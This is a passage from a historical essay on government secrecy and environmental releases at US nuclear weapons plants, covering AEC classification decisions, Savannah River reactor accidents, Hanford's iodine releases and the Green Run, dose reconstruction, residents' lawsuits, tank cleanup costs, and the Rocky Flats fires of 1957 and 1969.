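An early case concerned hospital patients whom Manhattan Project doctors had injected with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it, so that they could protect workers who handled the metal. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it revealed nothing the rules still protected. An AEC declassification officer rejected this in February 1947, writing that the report's "coldly scientific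 manner" would have a very poor effect on the public and that, without documents proving consent, the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit." The AEC's medical division then agreed with the commission's public relations staff that releasing the report would be unwise.

In an April 1947 memorandum, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made it a general rule not to release any document about human experiments that could turn the public against the agency or lead to lawsuits. He wanted such documents classified Secret, a higher grade than Confidential. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quoted the memorandum when it became public.

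The rule covered experiments, but for a time it also affected the plants' safety records. H. A. Fidler, who worked on declassification, noted in May that his colleagues were applying the rule to routine checks on workers who might have received too much radiation, and to accidents in which plutonium entered someone's body. Another colonel thought only deliberate experiments needed to be secret.

Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed much broader secrecy in September 1947. He wanted to make every record of exposure to classified substances Confidential, along with every document with information about "known medical or public health hazards." He would have allowed a medical paper to be unclassified only if it did not deal directly with the plants' hazards and would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the AEC and its contractors. It is not clear how much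 of this the AEC adopted, but the notes to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' report show that the agency's declassifiers regularly consulted Holland about medical papers.

They also consulted the insurance and public relations staff, at least until April 1949. In February 1948 the insurance branch reviewed a paper on the biochemical effects of radiation and metals and warned that it "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees." It did not object to publication, because it could not predict that the AEC's interests would be unjustifiably harmed. But officials who handled injury claims still had a say in whether workers could read evidence that might support a claim.

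The AEC's attempt to improve its ethics helped keep the plutonium injections secret. In letters written in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments on patients offer some hope of benefit and that doctors record the patients' consent. The AEC would declassify earlier secret experiments only if they had met these conditions. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, none of the 17 plutonium injections before Wilson's letters had met them. The AEC classified the doctors' full 1950 report on the injections as Confidential. The public could not get it until 1971, although plants were widely using its data to protect plutonium workers.

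President Truman's 1951 executive order limited classification to information that needed protection for national security, but it did not change secrecy under other laws. By then, officials had also learned to withhold information without classifying it. In January 1951, for example, the Air Force's surgeon general sent a medical school some conclusions about the effects of whole-body radiation. He said they were not classified but asked the school not to publicize them.

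It could also be hard to tell whether information was classified for security or to avoid embarrassment. In 1955 Willard Libby, the AEC's acting chairman, told Congress's atomic energy committee that a survey of radioactivity in the Pacific was classified Secret to avoid reviving Japanese fears about contaminated fish. Another reason was that he thought unfriendly governments could use news of bomb debris near Formosa (now Taiwan) to embarrass the United States.

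The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that AEC officials publicly declared that only national security justified secrecy, while privately citing publicity and liability as reasons for it. It also found that the government had concealed information about releases of radiation into the environment for reasons that went beyond security. The committee acknowledged that some officials may have sincerely believed that bad publicity threatened national security, a view that could justify classifying almost any embarrassing fact. Most of the committee's evidence from the 1940s concerns experiments on people and medical papers, so it does not establish how often the AEC kept reports of leaking tanks or faulty stacks secret for the same reasons.

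### The accidents at Savannah River

Classification kept outsiders from seeing safety reports. But senior DOE officials also seem not to have known about some of the worst reactor accidents at Savannah River, even though they had clearances and a clear need to know.

In 1985 a supervisor at the Savannah River Plant wrote a memorandum to his superiors at Du Pont, which ran the site's five reactors. He ranked the 30 "incidents of greatest significance" since 1957. In one, fuel rods had melted, and in another a chain reaction had nearly gone out of control. Two congressional committees released the memorandum at a hearing on September 30, 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*. By then, some of the accidents had been secret for up to 31 years.

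A smaller event had drawn Congress's attention in August 1988, when the P reactor's power surged unexpectedly while operators were restarting it. J. Dexter Peach of GAO testified at the hearing that there had been no danger of the reactor going out of control, "but nobody knew it at the time." In his prepared statement, *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach 1988), he treated the surge as evidence about the quality of DOE's oversight.

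There was pressure to keep the reactors running because they made tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nearly all American warheads. Half of any tritium stock decays in about 12 years, and Physics Today reported in 1988 that Pentagon sources expected a critical shortage by the following summer.

DOE at first said it had not known about the accidents until its inspectors began investigating the August surge. It withdrew this claim within days, and an assistant secretary acknowledged that Du Pont had reported the incidents to the department and, earlier, to the AEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

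The correction makes Du Pont look better and the government worse. The company had told the government about the accidents, but in 1988 the department's spokesmen did not know what was in their own agency's files. One reason may be that the plants had changed owners twice since 1957. Another may be that the reports arrived one at a time over 28 years, and it took a Du Pont employee to put 30 of them in one list. Neither explains why Congress and the plant's neighbors did not learn of the accidents until a hearing.

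Many other events never reached Washington through the normal channel. DOE required its sites to file "unusual occurrence" reports, but GAO found in December 1989 that Savannah River had reported only 39 percent of its significant reactor events to headquarters this way. Contractor staff left out events they considered insignificant. DOE had no written procedure for checking whether the contractor's internal system matched its own, so nobody was well placed to notice the omissions. According to GAO, DOE's Savannah River office ordered a year later that its representatives help review the contractor's reports.

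Du Pont did withhold some information. An internal company memorandum showed that it had known about a crack in a 16-inch steel pipe at the L reactor long before it told DOE, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates*. Slow reporting continued even after the publicity of 1988. In January 1989 operators damaged pipes and valves in an idle reactor after a routine test, and the plant's managers took nearly three days to report it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Management Blamed for A-Plant Errors* (1989). Richard Starostecki, a DOE safety official, had already warned that some senior DOE managers had an attitude to reactor safety similar to the space program's before the 1986 Challenger accident.

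A crack in a cooling pipe reveals very little about how many bombs a country has, and most of these failures could have happened without classification. Secrecy made them easier to tolerate, because the public could not ask what had happened to a report it did not know existed. Owners of civilian reactors, by contrast, had to report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made the reports public.

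### The case for secrecy

The people who ran the classification system had good reasons to start cautiously. The Soviet Union was trying to learn American bomb secrets and had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Nobody in 1947 could be sure which facts would help it, and the government couldn't make a fact secret again after publishing it.

Around 1950, a writer in Physics Today complained that the debate over secrecy was poor. The writer was tired of scientists who thought that "secrecy is the root of all evil" and of a congressman who had compared scientists to gossiping fisherwomen. The writer thought that the AEC had examined the problems of controlling information more thoroughly than anyone else, but that the public knew little about the results.

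The AEC's early leaders worried about secrecy. In 1945, before the AEC existed, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman argued that the country would benefit from releasing most information within years rather than decades. In 1955, the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than 5 percent of its medical research program was classified. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepted that some secrecy was justified and found that the government rarely classified the existence of experiments on people after about 1950.

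A frank report improves safety only if someone reads it and can make the plant change. Some defenders might also argue that engineers write more frankly when outsiders can't read their reports, and the Du Pont memorandum of 1985 was frank. But the department that could have made the plant change did not seem to know the history the memorandum described.

I find the military argument persuasive for power levels, cooling times and monthly output, and much less so for injuries, leaks and doses.

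 The committee's own test was similar: it thought that officials too often limited disclosure of precisely the matters that most affected the public.

### The openness initiative

In December 1993, after the Cold War had ended, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the department would open many of its records. She disclosed 204 previously unannounced US nuclear tests and gave figures for the plutonium that Hanford and Savannah River had made for weapons. Secrecy about radioactive releases had protected those plutonium totals.

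The initiative also led to the documents about publicity and lawsuits. In 1994 officials declassified the first year's minutes of the AEC's advisory committee for biology and medicine, along with the transcript of a 1950 Pentagon meeting on medical research. Searchers found the declassification officer's warning about a "devastating lawsuit" at Oak Ridge. GAO had listed 13 secret, deliberate releases of radiation in late 1993, and the Departments of Defense and Energy then found far more in their own files.

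The department's outside advisers thought the problem persisted after one round of disclosures. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Responsible Openness* argued that decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of the department, and that continuing lapses in providing complete and timely information were reinforcing the suspicion. It warned that this distrust was damaging relations with the communities around the plants.

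Declassification could release only records that someone had made and kept. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials with good reasons for secrecy often failed to ensure that the people they put at risk could later learn what had happened to them. In 1995, people who had lived downwind of nuclear releases were still asking whether they had been told everything.

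## Hanford: releases to air, ground and river, and their disclosure

From 1944, Hanford's plants released radioactive material into the air, the Columbia River and the soil. Hanford's scientists tracked much of it as it spread, but people living nearby could read almost nothing about it until 1986. Some people from the area later told the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments that they distrusted the government.

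### Iodine from the stacks

Iodine-131 from the separation plants' stacks was the most urgent problem. The wind carried it over farmland, where cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine, so a child who drank the milk could get a large dose in that small organ. According to the National Research Council's *Hanford Site History*, iodine-131 accounts for more than 90 percent of the radiation dose people received from Hanford.

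Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1992, according to the official reconstruction, as reported in Oregon State University Libraries' *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection*, a guide to the papers of a lawyer who represented residents. Nearly all of the iodine escaped in the first four years, for which Heeb calculated monthly releases.

| Years | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
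|---|---|
| 1944 | 2,000 |
| 1945 | 555,000 |
| 1946 | 96,000 |
| 1947 | 32,000 |
| 1948–1992 | about 55,000 (by subtraction) |

In 1943, before Hanford's first reactor started, bomb program researchers at the University of Chicago warned that iodine-131 could concentrate in the thyroid and cause harm. The program's scientists set a wartime limit of one rad a day from the isotope. That is more than a thousand times the daily dose from natural sources, although iodine-131 irradiates mainly the thyroid and natural radiation reaches the whole body. Hanford's scientists advised the contractors to let fuel cool for 54 to 62 days before dissolving it, but the average cooling time was often much shorter.

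DuPont, the wartime contractor, hired a meteorologist and drew up rules on which winds would disperse the gas safely. Michele Gerber, who later served as Hanford's official historian, describes these rules in *Michele Gerber’s Interview (2018)* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). She says that in 1945 the operators were in such a hurry that they dissolved fuel regardless of the wind.

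The war only partly explains Hanford's iodine releases. Japan surrendered in August 1945, but the stacks released more iodine in October than in any other month, about 92,000 curies. They released about 281,000 curies in the last four months of 1945, 41 percent of the total released by the end of 1947. Gerber attributes this to uranium that was already partway through a process of many weeks, which the plants had to finish. That explains why the managers dissolved the fuel, but not why they did it so soon. Another month of cooling would have eliminated more than 90 percent of the iodine in the fuel.

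Hanford's scientists measured radioactivity in the air, water, soil and plants for miles around. Farm animals were harder to check, because their owners would ask questions. In 1946 the site sent a biologist, Karl Herde, to farms near the Yakima River with two security agents, who introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be testing an instrument that could judge an animal's "health and vigor," and held it against the animal's thyroid when the farmer looked away. Herde recalled years later that news of an iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact." He added that other isotopes in the animals might have had military significance, so there were both public relations and security reasons for secrecy.

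The AEC reduced Hanford's releases to the air after it took over in 1947. An advisory panel told it that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate. A working group on stack gases began meeting in 1948, and its chairman wrote that "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present." Hanford cooled its fuel for longer and installed scrubbers, which wash iodine out of the exhaust. By 1949 daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

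The agency cooled the fuel longer without an outside regulator forcing it to, so self-regulation could work. But longer cooling was a fairly easy remedy. It delayed each batch of plutonium without reducing the amount, and the iodine-131 in the fuel fell by half every eight days that the managers waited. There was no such easy remedy for the river or the waste tanks.

According to Gerber, releases rose again as production grew in the early 1950s, because new silver-coated filters overheated and let iodine through. She dates the peak to about 1952, but this second peak must have been much smaller than the one in 1945. Releases leveled off in the mid-1950s.

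The public saw none of these figures. In 1948 the AEC prepared a pamphlet on how it handled radioactive waste, and the Defense Department objected that a description of Hanford's controls might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. On October 7, 1949, the commission decided to publish the pamphlet, which contained no specific numbers, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria."

### The Green Run

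Eighteen days later, representatives of the AEC, the Air Force and General Electric, which by then ran Hanford, met at the site and agreed to deliberately release a large amount of radioactive gas. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in August, and the United States wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Soviet separation plants, like Hanford's, would give off iodine and xenon, which instruments might detect.

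The Air Force had already tried tracking the gases from American plants by aircraft. It could follow those from Oak Ridge for about 15 miles, but lost those from Hanford within two miles because the new scrubbers worked so well. The planners therefore needed a stronger source. They also assumed that Soviet operators were in more of a hurry and would dissolve their fuel while it was still "green," or barely cooled.

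By then Hanford normally cooled its fuel for at least 90 days, but it cooled the Green Run fuel for only 16. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.04 days, so the fuel missed about 9.2 half-lives of decay. It therefore held about 590 times as much iodine-131 as it would have after 90 days. The operators also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine. Together, the two changes multiplied the release from each ton of fuel by about 5,900.

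The test began on the night of December 2, 1949 and lasted about 12 hours. By the official count, the stack released about 7,800 curies of iodine and 20,000 curies of xenon, which is less hazardous. The planners had predicted almost 4,000 curies of iodine, and GAO noted that a 1992 recalculation put the release at about 11,000. With normal cooling and scrubbing, the same fuel would have released little more than one curie of iodine. The test was probably Hanford's largest one-day release, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the iodine the site released in the 1940s. Nearly all the rest came from routine production.

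The plan required steady, light winds from the west or southwest, no rain, and a layer of air that would keep the gas aloft until it thinned out. These conditions did not hold. The plume sat over the area for several days before a storm blew it away, and far more iodine than expected landed close to the plant. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's radiation safety division, said he had decided to go ahead and had felt no pressure from the Air Force. Another contractor official told GAO that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had overruled it.

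Many workers measured radioactivity on plants and in animals and water, while an aircraft followed the plume for more than 100 miles. The experiment went badly in other ways too. The crews lost a weather balloon, air pumps failed, and so much iodine settled on the instruments that it was hard to tell how much was in the environment.

Some plants carried up to 400 times Hanford's own limit for iodine on vegetation, and some animals' thyroids held about 80 times its limit for animals. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* gives a higher figure, 600 times, for vegetation in the town of Kennewick. The limits applied to permanent contamination, and iodine-131 is short-lived, but grass at 400 times the limit would still take about 70 days to return to it by decay alone. Nobody seems to have estimated the doses the neighbors received.

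Herbert Parker, who ran the radiation safety work, reported that the risk to personnel had been "negligible," but that contamination had come close enough to significant levels that his staff would resist a repeat. His division, which normally had the authority to decide when operators could process fuel, had helped plan a test that set aside its own precautions. Nobody outside the project could have objected beforehand.

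Nobody warned the people living nearby, before or after the test. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepted that the test's purpose had to stay secret, because the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. But it pointed out that the government could have told people about the risk without revealing the purpose. With a warning, they could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate.

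A warning in 1949 might still have left out the main danger. The committee found that scientists did not yet know that milk was the chief way iodine reached people, and Healy thought Parker would have objected strongly to the test if he had known. But Gerber found notices from the 1940s in Richland's company newspaper that could be read as veiled warnings, and she says residents sometimes heard advice to buy commercial milk instead of using their own cow's. If she is right, somebody at Hanford already suspected that milk was a danger, but she accepts that the evidence is circumstantial.

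The Green Run may not have been very useful. The committee found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants mentioned it only in a list of uses of a certain instrument.

### Cooling water in the Columbia

Hanford's first eight reactors pumped water from the Columbia past the fuel, where it picked up radioactivity, then held it briefly and returned it to the river. During the war this had little effect on the river, according to Gerber, but then the AEC built more reactors and ran them at higher power, which took more water.

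Hanford's biologists followed the contamination closely. By the summer of 1947, it was double the previous year's level in some stretches of river and patches of mud. By the late 1950s, Gerber recalls, some fish contained up to 100,000 times as much radioactivity as fish had during the war. The wartime level was very low, so the dose may have been less alarming than the multiple suggests. The reactors also released chemicals. A film built up inside the water tubes, and by the mid-1950s operators were flushing it out about once a month. Some of the site's scientists thought the chemicals were almost a worse burden on the river than the radioactivity.

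The water was also very hot. The AEC limited its temperature as it left a reactor, but repeatedly raised the limit. By 1962 the water could come out within a degree of boiling, and some of it reached the river half an hour later. Managers feared that the heat would force them to shut the reactors down in summer, so they made a secret arrangement with the Department of the Interior under which Grand Coulee Dam, upstream, released cold water into the river for about four years.

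In this case the agency adjusted its limit to fit production. An outside regulator might have agreed to the same limits, since the country wanted the plutonium, but the agency would have had to argue for each increase. Another federal department knew about the heat and helped keep the reactors going.

In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the river to public fishing. He and others said this would cause a public relations problem, and officials also worried that contamination figures could reveal the site's plutonium output. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that, for both reasons, Hanford neither published measurements of contamination in the fish nor warned the public about it until many years later. Hanford staff did interview fishermen about how much fish they ate and when they caught it.

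Releases to the Columbia may have contributed to the closing of Hanford's old reactors from 1964. The usual explanation is that the AEC had plenty of plutonium, but Gerber doubts it because Savannah River was increasing its output at the time. She thinks Henry Jackson, a powerful senator from Washington State with access to the secret reports, realized that the river could not take any more releases. She describes this as one of several theories, but one with a good deal of evidence behind it.

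### Waste in the soil

The separation area poured its weakly radioactive water onto the ground, and managers relied on the soil to hold back the contamination. In the mid-1950s Hanford's geologists found that the water was forming mounds in the water table. Groundwater ran off these mounds in new directions, in some places opposite to its natural flow, so contamination could turn up where nobody expected it. The geologists studied this in secret, and plant managers looked for other places to put the water.

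The high-level waste in the underground tanks was much smaller in volume but far more dangerous. Staff suspected in 1954 that some tanks were leaking and confirmed it in 1956. None of the tanks was more than 13 years old, about half its design life.

According to Gerber, the managers reasoned that the tanks were in the middle of the site, miles from the river, and that they had many years to find a solution. They did not warn the public. Their estimate had some basis, since waste moves slowly through dry soil. Waiting had solved the iodine problem, but it would do little about the much longer-lived cesium and strontium in the tanks, and the tanks kept aging.

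### The release of the documents

In October 1983 DOE restarted Hanford's main separation plant, and Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, began to cover the site. She describes her reporting in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. In 1984 a worker risked losing a security clearance by phoning her to warn of a possible explosion at the plant. While following up, she obtained documents showing that the FBI had recently looked into 40 kilograms of missing plutonium.

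Early the next year a farmer named Tom Bailie invited her to Mesa, a small town across the river from Hanford. One couple there kept a map of cancers and early heart attacks among their neighbors. Other farmers remembered men in white protective suits who had taken soil samples in their fields and never explained why. Don Elle, Hanford's top radiological safety officer, told her that the department had not done off-site studies and "wouldn't expect to see anything." He may have meant studies of people's health, since Hanford's staff had been measuring radioactivity off-site for some 40 years.

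Dorn Steele's newspaper asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Others wanted them too, including the Hanford Education Action League, a Spokane citizens' group, and the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, D.C. After a long internal debate, DOE released 19,000 pages in March 1986. The newspaper had to go to court to get some of the most sensitive documents released later.

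The state government and the Yakama tribe were also pressuring DOE because they opposed its proposal to store the nation's high-level waste at Hanford. Gerber recalls that they found worrying historical records during their lawsuit. The state then asked the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) to investigate possible health effects.

The reporters calculated from the documents that Hanford had released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957, about a third more than the later official figure. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania released 15 to 24 curies of radioactive iodine.

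Two of the documents, routine reports from the radiation safety division, mentioned a production run with "green" fuel. Dorn Steele's story about it caused an outcry, and Tom Foley, Spokane's congressman, pressed for more information at a classified briefing. The government declassified most of the 1950 report on the test in 1989. The Air Force kept a few passages secret, which made some people suspect that the test had been a weapons trial or an experiment on the population. GAO read those passages and found no sign of either.

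The documents were hard to understand even after their release because they used code words and obsolete units. Gerber had to request the sources cited in their footnotes to work out what they meant. She waited six to ten months for one of these sources, DuPont's 18-volume history of its work at Hanford. It showed that managers had known that some releases were far above the Manhattan Project's own limits.

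### Reconstructing the doses

In 1986, a panel set up to consider the health effects recommended that the government work out how much radiation people had received. DOE gave the job to its own Pacific Northwest Laboratory, run by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a Hanford contractor. This resembled the old arrangement, but a panel of 18 people chosen by universities in Washington and Oregon soon took over the direction of the work, and CDC replaced DOE as its manager at the end of 1990. Battelle still did the calculations.

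The project linked four computer programs. Heeb's part estimated how much iodine left the stacks each hour. The next program used weather data to estimate where it landed. Another followed it into grass, milk and vegetables, and the last combined the result with a person's age, address and diet to estimate a dose. Heeb's 100 runs put the total iodine released from 1944 to 1947 at between 616,000 and 775,000 curies.

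GAO reported preliminary results showing that infants who drank milk from downwind farms between 1945 and 1947 may have received doses above the limits in force in 1993. The project's maps put Bailie and his neighbors among those with the highest estimated doses in the region.

At CDC's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the work of the project, known as HEDR. The council's *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* endorses the 685,000-curie estimate for the first four years. The reviewers trusted the power levels behind Heeb's calculation because Hanford's workers had constantly recorded the temperature of the water entering and leaving each fuel channel. The workers had done this carefully because they needed the figures to work out how much plutonium they had made.

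Residents at a public meeting in Richland suspected that DOE was still hiding some releases. The committee found no gaps in the daily operating records and thought that any accidents missing from the estimate would have added little to the total. If anything, it thought the estimate was too high, because Heeb had assumed that none of the iodine stuck to the ducts on its way out.

The later steps were weaker. The National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* lists several problems. Hanford had made few measurements in the 1940s that the researchers could use to check their model. They had no stated plan to compare its predictions with the existing measurements of soil, food and milk, and some of its inputs were wrong by a factor of 10. They had left out migrant farm workers and had not decided how much work to do on the river, a particular concern for some of the region's American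 Indian tribes. The committee still had a favorable overall impression but wanted to see the final report before making a judgment. According to Oregon State University Libraries, the Council's reviews did not fully endorse the project and treated it as a flawed attempt to produce defensible figures about the past.

The reconstruction therefore gives a good estimate of how much iodine left the stacks, but a much rougher estimate of the dose any particular child received.

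### Illness

CDC also wanted to know whether the iodine had made people sick. Before commissioning a study, it needed to identify enough people who had lived nearby in the 1940s, and it hired Gerber to help. Many of the small school districts had kept no proper rolls, so she sometimes counted faces in graduation photographs. CDC decided that a study was possible and in 1990 gave the contract to the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle. According to Gerber, the center's researchers found no statistically significant effect, which means that chance could account for any differences in disease they saw.

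This is evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Suppose doctors would expect 20 thyroid cancers in a group of people who had never been near Hanford. Chance alone would usually put the actual number between 11 and 29. If the iodine caused five more cancers, the total would probably still fall within that range, and a study of that size would usually miss them. Uncertain doses also make an effect harder to detect. When researchers have to estimate 50 years later how much milk a child drank and where it came from, they will put some people in the wrong exposure group, which tends to hide a real link between dose and disease.

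Hanford exposed its neighbors to radiation without telling them, and some received doses that regulators would not have allowed later. In 1990 the federal government admitted that it had put their health at risk. Nobody has shown that thyroid disease rose measurably across the population. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged the Green Run's effects on public health to be "quite limited," and the National Park Service goes well beyond the evidence when it states that the test caused long-term health problems for many residents. The far larger releases of 1945 may well have made some people ill. Much less is known about the river's effects because, as of Gerber's 2018 interview, nobody had studied whether the isotopes in it caused cancers of the digestive system.

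### The residents' lawsuits

Beginning in 1990, thousands of residents sued DuPont and General Electric. The companies did not dispute that the plants had released the iodine or that people had been in its path. They argued that Hanford had been a military necessity, that DuPont had worked for a profit of one dollar, and that nobody could prove that iodine had caused a particular person's cancer. They also argued that Washington State's law could not hold them responsible because the federal government was in charge of safety. They thus used the exemption that had kept outside regulators away from the plants as an argument against compensating the neighbors.

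Juries in two test cases found in favor of residents with thyroid cancer. These verdicts are consistent with the Seattle study, because a jury only has to decide whether radiation more likely than not caused one person's illness. A few heavily exposed people could have fallen ill without any visible change in the regional figures.

The litigation lasted 25 years and ended in 2015 with settlements for some of the residents. The parties did not disclose the amounts, which the Spokesman-Review describes as modest. The government had indemnified the companies, so taxpayers also paid about $100 million for the companies' lawyers, and the companies had little financial reason to settle early.

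### Leaking tanks and the cost of cleanup

Hanford's 177 tanks still hold about 56 million gallons of waste. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Hanford begins removing waste from 24th single-shell tank* (2026), the state assumes at least 68 of them have leaked in the past, and three are leaking now. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Hanford leaking tanks* reports that DOE found the first of these three in 2013, announced the second in 2021 after a year of checks, and added the third in August 2024.

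The current leaks are slow. In 2022 the worse of the two known leaks was releasing about 1.5 gallons a day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Washington and DOE reach an agreement on leaking Hanford tanks* (2022). That is about 550 gallons a year. At least a million gallons had already escaped, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford nuclear cleanup gets federal budget bump* (2026), and some of the contamination has reached the groundwater and the river.

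DOE has been pumping waste from the older tanks, which have one steel liner, into newer ones with two. By August 2026 it had removed about 3.5 million gallons from 24 of the older tanks, according to its *Hanford Marks 24th Tank Retrieval, Continuing Momentum Toward Accelerated Cleanup*. The permanent solution is to turn the waste into glass, which was originally supposed to be complete by 2019. The glass plant started in October 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster* reports that it had processed 115,000 gallons by June 2026, which is about 0.2 percent of the volume in the tanks.

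DOE estimated in April 2025 that the whole cleanup will cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. It had spent $65 billion by then. DOE expects to finish the active work no earlier than 2086 and to look after the site until 2100. The range is wide partly because DOE has not decided how to treat all of the waste. GAO estimated in March 2026 that closing the emptied tanks with grout, a kind of cement, could save $18 billion.

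Congress approved a record $3.2 billion for Hanford in the 2026 fiscal year. The Washington State Department of Ecology calculates in *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) that meeting the legal deadlines would have taken $6.15 billion. At $3.2 billion a year, even the lower estimate of the cleanup cost would take about 114 years to cover, ignoring inflation. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting the next year's budget by about $400 million.

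## Rocky Flats before 1989: fires, leaking drums and plutonium beyond the fence

At Rocky Flats, 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver, the danger to the neighbors was plutonium dust. Plutonium escaped from the plant in smoke from a fire in 1957 and in windblown soil about a decade later. People outside the plant learned of most of this only after a second fire, in 1969, led two scientists to test the soil.

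### Why plutonium catches fire

Plutonium reacts with oxygen in the air and gives off heat. A large piece loses that heat to its surroundings, but a thin shaving has much more surface for its weight, so it reacts and heats up faster. Cutting a one-centimeter cube into cubes a tenth of a millimeter wide multiplies its surface area by 100. Machinists at Rocky Flats produced shavings all day, and these could ignite without a spark.

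Plutonium burns without odor, smoke or flame until something else catches fire, according to a plant report cited in ChemRisk's *Accidents and Incidents at the Rocky Flats Plant* (1992), which was written for a state study of the plant's releases. The plant treated small plutonium fires as part of normal operations. It counted 623 reportable fires between 1955 and 1974, 387 of them in the plutonium areas. Staff did not report many other fires that stayed inside the equipment and clearly put nobody at risk.

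The machinists' sealed boxes, called gloveboxes, fueled these fires. Builders made many of them from Plexiglas, a flammable plastic, because they had trouble making airtight glass boxes that did not break. Fans kept the air pressure in the boxes low by drawing air out through filters. In a fire, the same draft could pull hot gas into the filters, which in 1957 were also flammable.

### The fire of 1957

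On the night of September 11, 1957, two guards in Building 71 smelled burning rubber and found 18-inch flames coming from a glovebox. According to the Department of Energy's *The September 1957 Rocky Flats Fire*, a guide to the records, a small amount of plutonium scrap had apparently ignited by itself. The scrap was in a more reactive crystal form than the building's designers had planned for. Dow Chemical, the contractor, was working with it in a temporary workshop until a new building was ready.

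The designers had considered Building 71 fireproof because it was concrete and contained little that could burn. They left out sprinklers and floor drains, partly because water can set off a chain reaction in plutonium. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split plutonium more readily, so an amount that is safe when dry may not be safe when wet.

Firefighters arrived within two minutes and then had to put on protective clothing and decide what to do. A fire department lieutenant wanted to use water, but a shift supervisor and a radiation safety specialist at first refused because they feared a chain reaction. At 10:24 p.m., 14 minutes after the guards found the fire, the crew tried carbon dioxide, which failed. A minute later, someone ordered the fans run at high speed to clear the fumes. At 10:37 the firefighters sprayed water, and the fire in the room was out within about a minute, with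 no chain reaction.

By then the fire had reached the exhaust system, where 620 filters, each two feet square, were burning. At 10:39 the exhaust system exploded and everyone left the building. Heat detectors at the filters should have sounded an alarm and shut down the fans, but staff had blocked the detectors to "eliminate operating difficulties." Very dark smoke rose 80 to 100 feet from the stack. The last of the fire went out at 11:28 the next morning.

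Dow's investigators wrote that people had known for some time that the filters could burn, but that no others on the market stopped contamination well enough. They also doubted that shutting off the fans would have been right, even though the draft had fed the fire.

After the 1957 fire, monitors suspected plutonium contamination at three places outside the plant. The state health service found nothing abnormal, and a few weeks later the plant's director of health physics declared the contamination "negligible". *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats*, a 1996 paper in Health Physics, used environmental measurements from the time to estimate the highest dose off the site at about 1.3 thousandths of a rem, less than two days of natural radiation. Other estimates put the release at 11 to 36 curies, about 150 to 500 grams of plutonium, which would imply higher doses.

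The investigating committee was made up of Dow officials and an AEC fire engineer, so the organizations responsible for the building also judged what had gone wrong. In October 1993 Colorado's health department and others were still asking DOE for information about the fire. DOE then had the guide to the records compiled, but readers needed a high-level clearance to enter the plant's own archive.

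### The fire of 1969

The 1957 investigators recommended removing flammable materials from the gloveboxes, using flame-resistant filters, storing plutonium away from the production area and improving the sprinklers. The AEC sped up the replacement of its combustible filters but remained undecided about sprinklers, because water might damage the filters. *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire* (Campbell, 2023) reports that the plant was installing sprinklers when the second big fire broke out, but that most were not yet in service.

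There had been plenty of warnings. Between 1966 and May 1969 the plant's fire department received reports of 164 fires. Thirty-one involved plutonium, including 10 in a single production building, 776/777. According to the AEC's accident report, there was no good estimate of how many plutonium fires had gone unreported.

On Sunday, May 11, 1969, a glovebox in that building caught fire. Plutonium had probably ignited by itself again, and the fire spread along the production line, which still contained a lot of Plexiglas and flammable shielding. Firefighters again had to use water. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* calls it the costliest industrial accident in the United States up to that time. The cleanup took about two years and involved some 600 workers. The plant then installed water sprinklers and more firewalls, and required all plutonium work to take place in inert gas.

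The plant had therefore followed the 1957 advice on filters but was years late with the advice on sprinklers and flammable gloveboxes. The new filters probably help explain why much less plutonium seems to have escaped in 1969 than in 1957, although the 1969 fire was far more destructive. Rebuilding the glovebox lines would have interrupted production for much longer than changing filters.

The AEC issued a press release on May 20, nine days after the fire, and another in November about its investigation. By then, two scientists were testing the soil.

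### The drums in the field

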